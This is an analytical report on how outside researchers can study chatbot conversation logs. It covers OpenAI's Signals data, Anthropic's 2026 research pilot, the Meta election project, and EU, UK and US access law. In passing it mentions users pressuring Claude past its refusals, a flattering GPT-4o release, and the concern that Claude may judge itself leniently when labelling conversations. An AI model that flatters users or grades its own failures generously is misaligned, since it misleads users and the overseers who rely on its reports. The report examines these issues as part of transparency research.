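The categories are also limited, as none of the 23 labels is for politics or any kind of harm. A question about which candidate opposes a new road would most likely count as a search for specific information, along with questions about film stars and train stations. OpenAI (2026) launched Signals to inform decisions about jobs, training and economic policy, and the spreadsheets match work requests with a US government list of job activities.

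Outsiders can estimate the number of messages on broad topics. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, so practical guidance, at its latest share, would account for about 700 million of them. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for questions about voting, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of messages they make up.

Reporting on a rare harm would require a larger sample as well as a new label. If 0.01% of messages suggest psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a random sample of a million contains about 100 of them worldwide. That is right at the limit below which OpenAI withholds a figure, so the count for any one country would be too low to publish. A sample of 100 million would contain about 10,000, enough to report a global trend and figures for some large countries.

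The classifiers for Signals are also given too little of each conversation to recognise some harms. Ten earlier messages are enough to identify a translation request, but not to detect that a user has become convinced over three months that aircraft are following him.

Outsiders can check some of this because OpenAI publishes the full instructions it gives its classifiers. Anyone can try them on public conversations, much as the AI Observatory did with Anthropic's method for selecting work conversations. OpenAI tested its classifiers against human judgment on WildChat because it had promised that nobody would read the messages it was studying. But a classifier that does well on WildChat may do worse on a company's own logs, as outside teams that worked with Anthropic in 2026 found with some of their questions.

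Nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis on the original messages, draw a new sample or try a different definition of suicidal planning. Outsiders also can't distinguish a company that studied a question and withheld the results from one that never studied it. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has hidden an embarrassing result in this way, but their published reports can't rule it out.

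### Why companies do not release more

Companies most often cite privacy, which is a strong reason to keep the text of conversations secret. OpenAI promises to publish "patterns, not people". Each additional table also slightly weakens the protection for everyone in the data, so the privacy budget limits how much OpenAI can publish. But it already publishes 24 spreadsheets, including breakdowns by whether users' first names are typically masculine or feminine. It could replace one of these with a table on answers about elections, with no loss of privacy if the new table covered the same people and used the same amount of noise.

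Companies also worry about competitors. Tamkin and colleagues write that usage data could reveal a provider's customers to its rivals, and that publishing even the most common uses of Claude might harm Anthropic commercially. OpenAI's world map is consistent with the same concern, since it ranks countries by messages per person but does not give the number of messages. That number would be useful to rivals and to anyone trying to calculate exposure. A company could give it to a regulator in confidence, so the concern about competitors is mainly an argument against publication.

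Some results could help people misuse a chatbot. Anthropic withholds descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but is willing to publish what they were trying to do. This seems a sensible distinction, and it affects only a small part of the data.

Another reason is that users might feel watched if they learned that a company analyses their conversations at all. Anthropic responded by publishing a detailed account of its tool. That is better than building one in secret, but it may reassure researchers more than it reassures users who had assumed that nobody analysed their conversations.

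Bad publicity probably matters too, although companies don't list it among their reasons. Within days, Platformer covered OpenAI's estimates under the headline *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Lawyers can also quote such figures. A competitor with just as many users in crisis avoids both problems if it never counts them, so as long as publication is voluntary, the companies that measure harm most carefully may look the worst.

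## Outside researchers working through a company's system

Outsiders can design an analysis for a company to run on its logs, even though they cannot rerun the company's own analyses. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with three research teams. Each team wrote questions about people's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic answered them using Anthropic Insights, the tool described in the previous section. The teams received counts and short descriptions of groups of conversations, but never the text of the conversations.

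Anthropic (2026) believes no outsiders had previously run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. OpenAI worked with researchers at Harvard and Duke on its 2025 study of ChatGPT use, but as partners in a joint paper.

The first team, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, asked what work people bring to Claude and who directs that work. Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab asked how people feel while using Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, asked how much time programmers save with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

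### From proposal to publication

Anthropic chose the teams itself. It wanted expertise that its own staff lacked, but it also picked people it already knew and trusted to tolerate the problems of a first attempt. Work began in February 2026. Anthropic wrote a guide to what the tool could do, and each team submitted a proposal listing questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the chatbot pushed back on the user. Anthropic says its staff helped with the wording and checked for legal risk, but did not steer teams away from unflattering subjects.

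Anthropic then ran the questions on WildChat, the public collection discussed earlier, to show the teams what kind of results they would get. The teams could then revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them.

For the full runs, Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations per team from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford got ordinary Claude chats, and METR got Claude Code sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic improve its models with their data. Anthropic left out business customers and everyone who reached Claude through an API.

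Before passing on the results, Anthropic's staff read the description of every group of conversations and removed or edited some:

| Study | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic gave the teams a brief reason each time. It says it removed descriptions of misuse only if they showed how users had got around its safeguards. According to the Stanford paper, however, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies. Someone who read only the paper might conclude that the data contained no misuse, but one of the published groups consists of users who pressured Claude to get past its refusals.

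The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft. The agreements let Anthropic review the drafts for four things: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic asked for some corrections, which it says concerned how the drafts described the tool.

Accuracy is potentially the broadest of the four rights, because a company could call almost any unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. There is no sign that Anthropic used it this way, but an agreement would be safer if it let the company object only to factual errors about the method.

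### The privacy test

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. Anthropic asked them to act as a competent outsider who could use public records, social media and the best available AI models. It also asked them to look for ways to expose an organisation's secret plans or a small group, such as the members of one local congregation.

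The specialists could not identify any users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project because the group's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Many unrelated people used the project, so the link did not identify anyone. Anthropic still plans to change how Claude writes the descriptions, check future releases for similar links itself, and substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. A higher minimum will protect users better, but it will also hide more of the rare harms that the tool already tends to miss.

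This is good evidence that the published results are safe, but someone could still find a cleverer method later, and Anthropic can't recall data that others have downloaded. The test didn't cover Anthropic's servers or what its staff can see.

### Consequential work, and who directs it

The Stanford team was the first of the three to publish its full results. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. Claude rated how much was at stake in each one, considering whether the user could undo the result, who would see it and how much harm a mistake could do. In 34% of conversations, there was no task to rate. The last column below applies the paper's percentages to all conversations:

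| Level | Example | Share of rated conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for colleagues | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% |

The paper reports that 56% of the conversations that could be rated were consequential or higher. Anthropic's summary described this as "over half of Claude conversations", but the share of all conversations is about 37%. The paper's separate count of 19,447 high-stakes conversations, or 7.8% of the total, supports the lower figure.

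The paper's own abstract has a similar problem. It says that Claude actively taught the user something in 67% of conversations, but this excludes the 30% in which users were not trying to learn anything. Claude taught in 47% of all conversations (117,544).

Even 37% is a lot of consequential work, although "consequential" covers anything from a delicate email to a company's budget forecast. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes, with about a quarter of those conversations in the top category. People also seemed to take more care when the stakes were higher. Conversations averaged 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones, and 13% of users took Claude's output unchanged, compared with 21% for ephemeral tasks.

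In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. Claude did most or all of the work in 18%, though this share ranged from 59% for slide presentations to 5% for personal medical guidance. The medical figure is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that people judged the advice well, since a patient can direct a conversation and still believe a wrong answer. The 72% doesn't describe all use of Claude, because the data left out Claude Code and Cowork, products in which Claude carries out longer tasks by itself.

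About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, which the researchers define as anything that slowed the user down. The most common cause was an unclear request that Claude misunderstood. Information Claude made up accounted for 8.3% of the friction cases, or about 4% of all conversations. The 4% figure isn't an error rate, because a conversation may have continued smoothly if the user believed a fact Claude invented. Those are the errors a regulator would most want to count.

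### Claude's judgements about Claude

All of these percentages come from Claude's answers to the researchers' questions. To test each question, Shao and colleagues picked ten WildChat conversations at random, labelled them by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. Claude was right only 56% of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until Claude labelled all the test conversations correctly.

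Ten conversations are too few to establish that a question works. If Claude mislabelled a quarter of all conversations, it would still get ten out of ten right about 6% of the time. A perfect score is also much easier to reach by repeatedly changing the instructions and testing them on the same ten conversations. The researchers ran the revised questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but mainly to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. This can show whether every conversation was put in the same category, but not whether Claude chose the right category for each.

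The researchers could not repeat the hand check on conversations from Claude's own users because they were not allowed to read them. They acknowledge this, but still expect that Claude misclassified only a small number. They may be right, but the hand check can't establish this because it covered other conversations.

Anthropic's own researchers get around the problem by revising their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't do this, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review after every attempt. WildChat was an imperfect substitute, because some questions that had worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

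Anthropic removed all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions before handing over the rest, because they were very odd and it strongly suspected that the question's wording had misled Claude. The decision was probably sensible, but outsiders can't check it without the missing results. Anthropic could have released them with a warning instead.

Using Claude to judge its own conversations could also bias the results. When a conversation goes wrong, Claude has to decide whether the user or the chatbot caused the trouble, and it might be lenient with itself. But Anthropic warns in its guidance that Claude tends to find fault even in ordinary answers. Nobody has measured which tendency was stronger in the Stanford data.

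The early Oxford results show another way the judge could affect the findings. Users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and they pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed. Warmth may well improve people's mood, but if the same model rates both sides of a conversation, the chatbot's friendliness could also lead the model to rate the user as happier. The Oxford team also found that patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing, which makes it less likely that Claude's ratings of users are arbitrary.

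METR asked Claude to guess how long each programming task would have taken without AI, and compared the guess with the time the user actually spent. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. The study is larger than an earlier test of a similar method by METR (2026), which used only the Claude Code sessions of seven of its own technical staff. METR checked Claude's guesses against known completion times from a study of developers and found a correlation, but the guesses could still be consistently too high or too low. If Claude always guessed double the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimated speed-up would be twice what it should be.

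At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's page still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished.

Donated conversations could provide a better check on Claude's labels. If a few thousand Claude users let researchers read their chats, the researchers could label the chats by hand, run the same questions through the tool and see where Claude went wrong. The donors would not be typical users, but unlike WildChat's users, they would at least be using Claude.

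### Independence by permission

Social media researchers had faced many of these issues in a much larger collaboration. In 2020, Meta let a group of outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected users during the US presidential election. Some users agreed to leave the platforms for a while or had their feeds changed, and the researchers surveyed them repeatedly. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds, for example, reduced their political knowledge but not their polarisation. The first four of 17 planned papers appeared in July 2023, two years behind schedule.

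The project's official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attended more than 500 hours of meetings and had access to drafts and emails. In *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model. The academics had "independence by permission", because they controlled the design and interpretation of the studies only within limits Meta had set. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed the academics had full independence throughout.

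Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that independent research should not rely wholly on the company's money. He also thinks researchers should have the raw data, be able to learn from insiders how the platform works, and help decide which work comes first.

Meta paid for the 2020 project, although the academics took no money for themselves. Anthropic paid for the runs in its pilot, while the Stanford team had a grant from its own university. Funding seems the easiest of these problems to fix. At the price Anthropic published in 2024, running its tool on 250,000 conversations would cost about $120. A university could afford many times that to ask more questions, but it would still need Anthropic to run the tool.

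The academics in the Meta project did not have the raw data on individual users either, but they could inspect the code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's staff tried different analyses. The teams in Anthropic's pilot got only one full run, so in this respect they had less freedom than the Meta academics, whose independence Wagner questioned.

Wagner's condition about insiders is harder to judge. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Meta had provided nearly all the data the academics requested and had not tried to influence the research. But researchers can only request data they know exists. Academics working on one paper wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta told them they could not have it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was working with network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding.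 Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

Anthropic's partners also had to rely on the company to tell them what was possible. It helped that Anthropic had published a detailed description of its tool and put METR in touch with its economists. But each study used a new random sample, and the pilot did not follow the same users over time. A team could not have used it to learn whether months of conversation had changed someone's views, even if Anthropic had the records.

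Wagner's concern about the order of work applies less to the pilot, because Anthropic's partners each chose their own subject. Meta's staff had recommended starting with the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. This had a practical basis, since experiments are quicker to analyse, but it also meant that the first headlines were favourable to Facebook. The choice of partners is more of a problem, because both companies chose researchers they already knew.

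The company also publishes its own account of the results. When the first papers came out, Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, wrote that they added to the evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press called this "aggressive spin", and the academics disagreed with it. Wagner pointed out that hardly anyone had claimed social media was the only cause. Anthropic did nothing comparable, but it published its summary, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, in August 2026, before two of the three teams had finished writing. The summary also included the inflated figure for consequential work, which makes Claude look more important to its users than it is.

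Anthropic's best answer to such criticism is that its agreements explicitly let the teams publish findings inconvenient for the company. It also released the exact results the teams received, so anyone can reanalyse them or dispute the conclusions. But those results cover only questions that somebody asked and Anthropic agreed to run. The pilot also seems to have had no observer like Wagner, so most of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from Anthropic. An observer who could see rejected questions and redacted results would make the company's assurances much easier to believe.

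### What a company can still withhold

Anthropic's right to protect confidential information had little effect on the pilot, probably because the questions were about ordinary use. It was much more restrictive in a separate project that autumn, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

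A study of elections could run into the same obstacle. Researchers need the total number of conversations to calculate exposure, and companies treat that number as commercially sensitive. Anthropic's partners received percentages from a sample, which don't show how many conversations Claude has in a week.

Needing a company's permission can influence researchers even when the company redacts nothing. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has invited researchers to express interest in future studies without promising how many it will accept. A team that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to embarrass the company. METR has more to lose than most teams because it now has employee-like access for assessing the risks of Anthropic's models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's frankness about the redactions suggests that this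 has not made it timid, though a less established team might be more careful.

### Why the pilot says little about politics

None of the three studies measured political influence. A future team could use the same tool to find out how often people ask Claude whom to vote for, whether it recommends a candidate, and which sources it cites. The results would be more representative than those from shared or donated conversations, and would cover questions the company might not have thought to ask.

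The sample would have to be much larger, or Anthropic would have to select political conversations first. At the American share mentioned earlier, about 0.5%, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 1,250 conversations about elections. Shao and colleagues compared only the 19 countries that had at least 2,000 conversations in their data, and a country with 2,000 would have about ten on elections. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size, which would make national results even harder to obtain.

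Even a large sample of conversations would not show whether Claude had changed anyone's vote, because few people tell a chatbot afterward how they voted. Researchers would need to survey users before and after the election, and ideally vary what the chatbot told them, much as the academics in the Meta project varied people's feeds. Anthropic could invite users to take part in such an experiment, which would require their consent.

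## Access required by law, and proposals to widen it

Anthropic's partners could study conversations with Claude because Anthropic agreed, but from January 2027 researchers in the EU will be able to request data about ChatGPT even if OpenAI would rather not share it. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE), making it the first chatbot in the strictest tier of the DSA.

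That tier starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules. Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, counts about €870 million in DSA fines so far. The shopping sites AliExpress and Temu account for €750 million. The remaining fine, on X, is the only one that concerned researchers' access to data.

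### What OpenAI must report

OpenAI will have to assess every year whether ChatGPT endangers elections, public security, fundamental rights, children or users' mental health, and reduce the risks it finds. AI companies already test their chatbots under laboratory conditions, but Mast (2026) argues in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the assessment should also look at how people in the EU use the service in practice. For elections, OpenAI would have to search its logs for political questions, which none of the 23 labels in its Signals data covers. But the DSA does not require any particular figure, so OpenAI could instead submit a general description of its safeguards.

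Independent auditors must check the company's compliance once a year, though the company chooses them. The first large platforms under the DSA assessed their risks in August 2023 but did not publish the reports until November 2024. With a similar delay, ChatGPT's first public report would appear in spring 2028.

OpenAI must also publish a searchable record of its ads, which it began showing in ChatGPT across Europe a week before the designation. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" about the conversations in which they want to appear. She wants OpenAI to publish the hints for each ad, because they would show whether a company can ask to advertise in conversations where someone describes symptoms or a family quarrel. The DSA requires disclosure when an ad targets particular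 groups of people, but OpenAI could argue that a hint selects a conversation rather than a group.

The Commission and the Irish regulator can demand internal data from OpenAI and require it to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. They may use this information only to check compliance, so the public would hear about it mainly if it led to a case.

### How a researcher applies for internal data

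Article 40(4) of the DSA lets outside researchers see data that a company has not published. The law firm Hannes Snellman reprints the article in *Art. 40 DSA*, and the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025). For ChatGPT it would work like this:

1. The researchers decide what data they need. OpenAI must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but they may also ask for things the catalogue leaves out. The Irish regulator expects them to check first whether public data would do, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.
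2. They apply through an EU website, either to Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for ChatGPT, or to the regulator in their own country. A regulator elsewhere makes an initial assessment and forwards it to Ireland for the decision.
3. Coimisiún na Meán checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and can keep the data safe. They must show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or a company's response to one. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.
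4. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends OpenAI a formal request or tells the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons. The request states how and by when OpenAI must provide access.
5. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so on only two grounds: that it has no access to the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
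6. If OpenAI still objects, it can ask for mediation and pay for it. The regulator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the talks fail. Either side can go to court at any time.

If every step, including mediation, took the full time allowed, OpenAI would not have to give access to any data for nearly eight months. A team that applied in the first week of January 2027 might still be waiting for the regulator's initial decision when France votes for a president that spring. The team could study the election afterwards if OpenAI still had the records.

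These conditions exclude most journalists, who usually work for commercial publishers rather than research organisations. They also exclude studies with no bearing on the EU, so a German university could not use Article 40(4) to study ChatGPT's answers to voters in Ohio.

The Commission had social media in mind when it listed examples of data that researchers may request, but several also suit chatbots. These include records of what individual users saw, results of tests on new features and logs of changes to moderation systems. Researchers could ask how many people in each country put election questions to ChatGPT and what a random sample of them were told. They could also request results from trials like the one OpenAI ran before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, wondered whether the right might even extend to training data or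 the model itself (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*).

The route is new, so nobody knows how much access the regulator will grant. AlgorithmWatch asked about chatbots and the European elections in February 2024, 20 months before the procedure started working. The week it did, in October 2025, the group applied through the German regulator for data on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch says it wants to know how many people still visit a website after a search and how many read only the summary. Only Google can count the people who never leave the results page, since a newspaper can see only that its own visitor numbers have fallen.

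By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests about various companies but had received no data, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to investigate AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only its application for access.

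### Why a right to public data yields little

Article 40(12) offers a quicker route, in which researchers apply directly to the company, without a regulator's approval, for data that is publicly accessible in its online interface. They do not have to belong to a research organisation, so campaign groups and other non-profits qualify if they meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and need.

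Article 40(12) of the DSA, which gives researchers access to publicly accessible data, covers an enormous number of posts on X but far less on ChatGPT. Paying ChatGPT users can create custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions, and list them for anyone to find. A researcher could count how many offer therapy or voting advice, but could not see what people discuss with them. It is unclear whether Article 40(12) covers shared conversations, because ChatGPT has no public directory of them. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, conclude that OpenAI therefore does not disseminate them to the public in the DSA's sense. They were interpreting the definition of an online platform, so a regulator applying Article 40(12) could decide differently.

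The right might be more useful for prompt audits. Anyone can type a question into a search engine and see the results, so a researcher could argue that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible too. The Commission fined X partly because its terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. If the Commission took the same view of a chatbot's answers, European researchers could send ChatGPT automated questions with much less fear of having their accounts blocked. OpenAI would presumably object that an answer nobody has asked for yet is not public data. Even if researchers won that argument, they would see only the answers to their own questions, not what voters ask.

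### Does the law cover ordinary chat?

Suppose one chat log shows a voter asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election and then discussing which one to choose. The DSA should now cover the list of names but may not cover the advice, according to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but doesn't specify which parts of it count as one. PYMNTS reported in 2025 that OpenAI's user figures include only people who use search, but the designation names ChatGPT without singling out a feature. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University considers it an open question whether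 the Commission will apply the rules to the whole service.

Earlier decisions point towards a narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. In January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp for Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, and left out private messages.

WhatsApp is a weak comparison for ChatGPT, partly because people on WhatsApp know whether they are posting to a channel or writing to a friend. ChatGPT automatically determines whether to search the web, often in the middle of a conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of prompts. WhatsApp's private messages also pass between people, whereas OpenAI's own product writes half of a ChatGPT conversation.

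That last fact also gives OpenAI its best argument for a narrow reading. The DSA regulates intermediaries, companies that store or pass on what others have written. Mast finds the search engine label defensible, since the law allows results "in any format", but he accepts that some of the rules fit a chatbot badly because it produces its own content. The alternative label, online platform, would have fitted worse. Stan points out that online platforms are protected from liability for what their users upload, which makes little sense for text that OpenAI's model generates.

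Lorente and Gardhouse would count answers given without a web search as search, because the model learned from much of the internet and meets the same need for information. That stretches the word a long way, since the same reasoning would cover a librarian who answers questions from what they have read. A more convincing argument relies on the duty to assess risks from a service and its "related systems". The same model writes the searched and unsearched answers, and both depend on what the user said earlier. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think the chat function could count as a related system, and the Commission has said its powers of investigation extend to related systems.

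If the law is read narrowly, to cover only answers that used a web search, researchers could be denied much of the evidence about harm. Answers without a search are more likely to be out of date, so a study limited to searched answers would probably make ChatGPT look more accurate than it is. The long, intimate conversations behind the lawsuits over suicide and delusions may contain hardly any web searches, so a narrow reading would restrict mental health researchers the most.

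### What data protection law allows

A company cannot normally give outsiders its customers' conversations, but the European Commission regards a formal request under Article 40(4) as creating a legal obligation under the General Data Protection Regulation, even for sensitive subjects such as health and political opinions. OpenAI would therefore not have to ask each user for consent. The researchers need their own legal ground, typically a task in the public interest, and must show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data.

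This allows approved researchers to examine conversations, but it doesn't allow anyone to put the logs online. The regulator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers analyse data without taking it away. Its operator must give each researcher a personal login, show them only the data covered by the request and keep a record of what they do. The researchers publish their findings, which must respect users' rights.

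A separate EU competition law shows how hard it would be to release the text more widely. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). One way to anonymise searches is to release only those that many people have typed. The Commission has moved to a method based on the length of a search and the names in it. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes this method as an improvement that still has weaknesses.

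Chat logs would be harder to anonymise than search logs. Thousands of people search for "weather Dublin", but three paragraphs someone types about their marriage will almost always be unique. Releasing only prompts that many people have typed would leave out nearly everything of interest, and a looser rule would expose people.

### Britain and the United States

In June 2025 the British Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which lets ministers require online services to share information with independent researchers who study online safety. A few weeks later Ofcom published a report on researchers' access that set out three options: clarify what existing law already permits, create new duties for a regulator to enforce, or set up an independent body to stand between companies and researchers. An intermediary would suit chat logs well, because one specialised organisation could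 check applications and run the secure system without each university needing its own copy.

The Act gives no access to data until ministers make regulations on who qualifies, what they may see and who pays. Their power to make these regulations covers only services under the Online Safety Act. In 2024 Ofcom explained that a chatbot comes under that law if it searches several websites or lets users share content with one another, which left some private chatbots outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

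Ofcom can already demand information from the services it regulates. If a coroner asks, it can also obtain records of how a child who has died used a service. A British family in the position of Adam Raine's parents might therefore learn something about how their son used the service, even if they could not unlock his phone.

US law gives researchers no general right of access. Senators have introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act several times since 2021 to create one for social media, but Congress has not passed it. Some states instead require companies to report specific information. From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law will require operators to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of how often they referred users to crisis services, and a description of how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal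 information, and the office will publish the data.

These counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose one operator reports 50,000 referrals and another 5,000. The first may have more users in distress, more users overall or a better detector. Neither count includes people the detector missed. The state could learn much more by also asking for the number of users and the results of a hand check on a small random sample.

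American companies can also challenge reporting duties as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report only the number of crisis referrals is less open to this objection than a duty to report which political answers a company considers misleading.

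### Publishing what people ask about

Marsh's proposal for a "Google Trends for AI" is named after Google Trends, a free website where anyone can see how interest in a subject has changed. Google Trends takes a sample of searches, divides the number of searches for a term by all searches in that place and period, then scales the results so that the highest point is 100. It does not show terms that very few people have searched for.

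A version for chatbots would need to group conversations by subject as well as keyword, because keywords miss too many political questions. It would also need to show volume, because on the scale from 0 to 100, a rise from 20 to 100 could mean 50 extra prompts or 5 million. Even broad ranges, such as "10,000 to 50,000 prompts", would make exposure much easier to estimate.

Such a tool would show what people ask, but not what the chatbot answers or whether anyone believes it. Its main benefit would be more realistic prompt audits. In an invented example, an audit finds faults in 2% of answers about polling dates, 10% of answers about party positions and 30% of answers about candidates' private lives. The simple average is 14%. If the tool showed that these subjects made up 60%, 30% and 10% of election questions, weighting the results by those shares would give a fault rate of about 7%. Researchers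 would also learn which subjects they had forgotten to test.

The risk to privacy would be low if the provider left out small counts and added noise, as OpenAI already does for Signals. Manipulation might be a bigger problem. A campaign could run thousands of automated prompts about a rival's alleged scandal, then tell reporters that everyone was asking about it. The provider could filter out much of this traffic, but outsiders would have to trust its filter and depend on its choice of categories. They couldn't look up delusions, for example, if the company had no category for them.

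### Reading the conversations

In a 2024 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas argues for giving researchers data on how people really use AI. The data could come both from users, who can donate their conversations, and from companies, which can share what they hold. Each source can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

Donation would work better with shared infrastructure. Each team tends to build its own upload tool, consent form and filter for personal details, then recruits a few hundred people. A common service could do this once for many studies. It could also invite a random sample of the population and pay them, as good survey companies do. If 5,000 people each contributed 200 conversations a year, researchers would have a million a year. If the share about elections matched that for Claude in the United States, about 5,000 of those would concern elections.

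Researchers could also ask volunteers who share their chat histories about their opinions and votes, which chat logs don't contain. The researchers would control the project and choose the questions. A provider would struggle to stop them in the EU, where users have a right to their data. Selection bias would remain, since even well-paid volunteers may withhold their most embarrassing conversations. A service that held people's whole histories in one place would also become a valuable target for thieves and police.

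In a secure research environment, outsiders could study a random sample of all the provider's conversations, which would avoid that bias. They could write their own definitions, read enough conversations to see whether a classifier worked, and try again if it didn't. The Stanford team in Anthropic's pilot could do none of this with Claude's real conversations. Some questions would need only a modest sample. If researchers graded 1,000 randomly chosen answers about voting and found faults in 2% of them, the true rate would very probably be within one percentage point of that.

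The EU's rules allow either the company or a third party to run the environment. A company that hosts it could watch which analyses the researchers try and prepare its reply before they publish. An independent host avoids this problem but has to receive a copy of the data, which is a real disadvantage when the conversations are about health or politics.

Another proposal is to place evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, as Anthropic has done with METR for the risks of its models. They can see information that isn't in chat logs, such as hidden instructions, failed tests and staff doubts like those about the flattering GPT-4o. But they need the company's permission, as the teams in Anthropic's pilot did. The annual audits under the DSA are compulsory, though they would be more convincing if a regulator chose the auditors.

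| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Risk to users' privacy | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public trends tool | Which subjects people raise, where and when | Low, without small counts | Anyone, within the provider's categories |
| Analysis run by the provider, as in Anthropic's pilot | Counts and descriptions of conversations | Low | Researchers, if the company agrees |
| Shared donation service | Volunteers' histories, with their survey answers | High for volunteers if security fails | Researchers |
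| Secure research environment | What the chatbot told a random sample of users | Moderate, since researchers may read text | Researchers, if a regulator or the company approves |
| Evaluators inside companies | Internal tests, instructions and decisions | Depends on whether they read chats | Evaluators and the company |

The trends tool and the secure environment would complement each other. For example, the public could use the tool to notice a sudden rise in questions about a false polling date, and approved researchers could then use the secure environment to find out what the chatbot had answered.

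### Cost and trade secrets

Estimates of what a single large platform spends on complying with the DSA range from $150 million to €260 million a year, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The lower figure comes from a technology trade association's research centre and the higher one from a German foundation. Both cover compliance in general, including data access. The strictest duties begin at 45 million users, so small companies are exempt from them, but a growing company might want to avoid reaching that threshold.

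Computing costs little compared with staff time, because lawyers and privacy specialists have to examine each project. A standard sample shared by many teams would spread this work over more studies. Regulators also need money, and Coimisiún na Meán could easily become a bottleneck.

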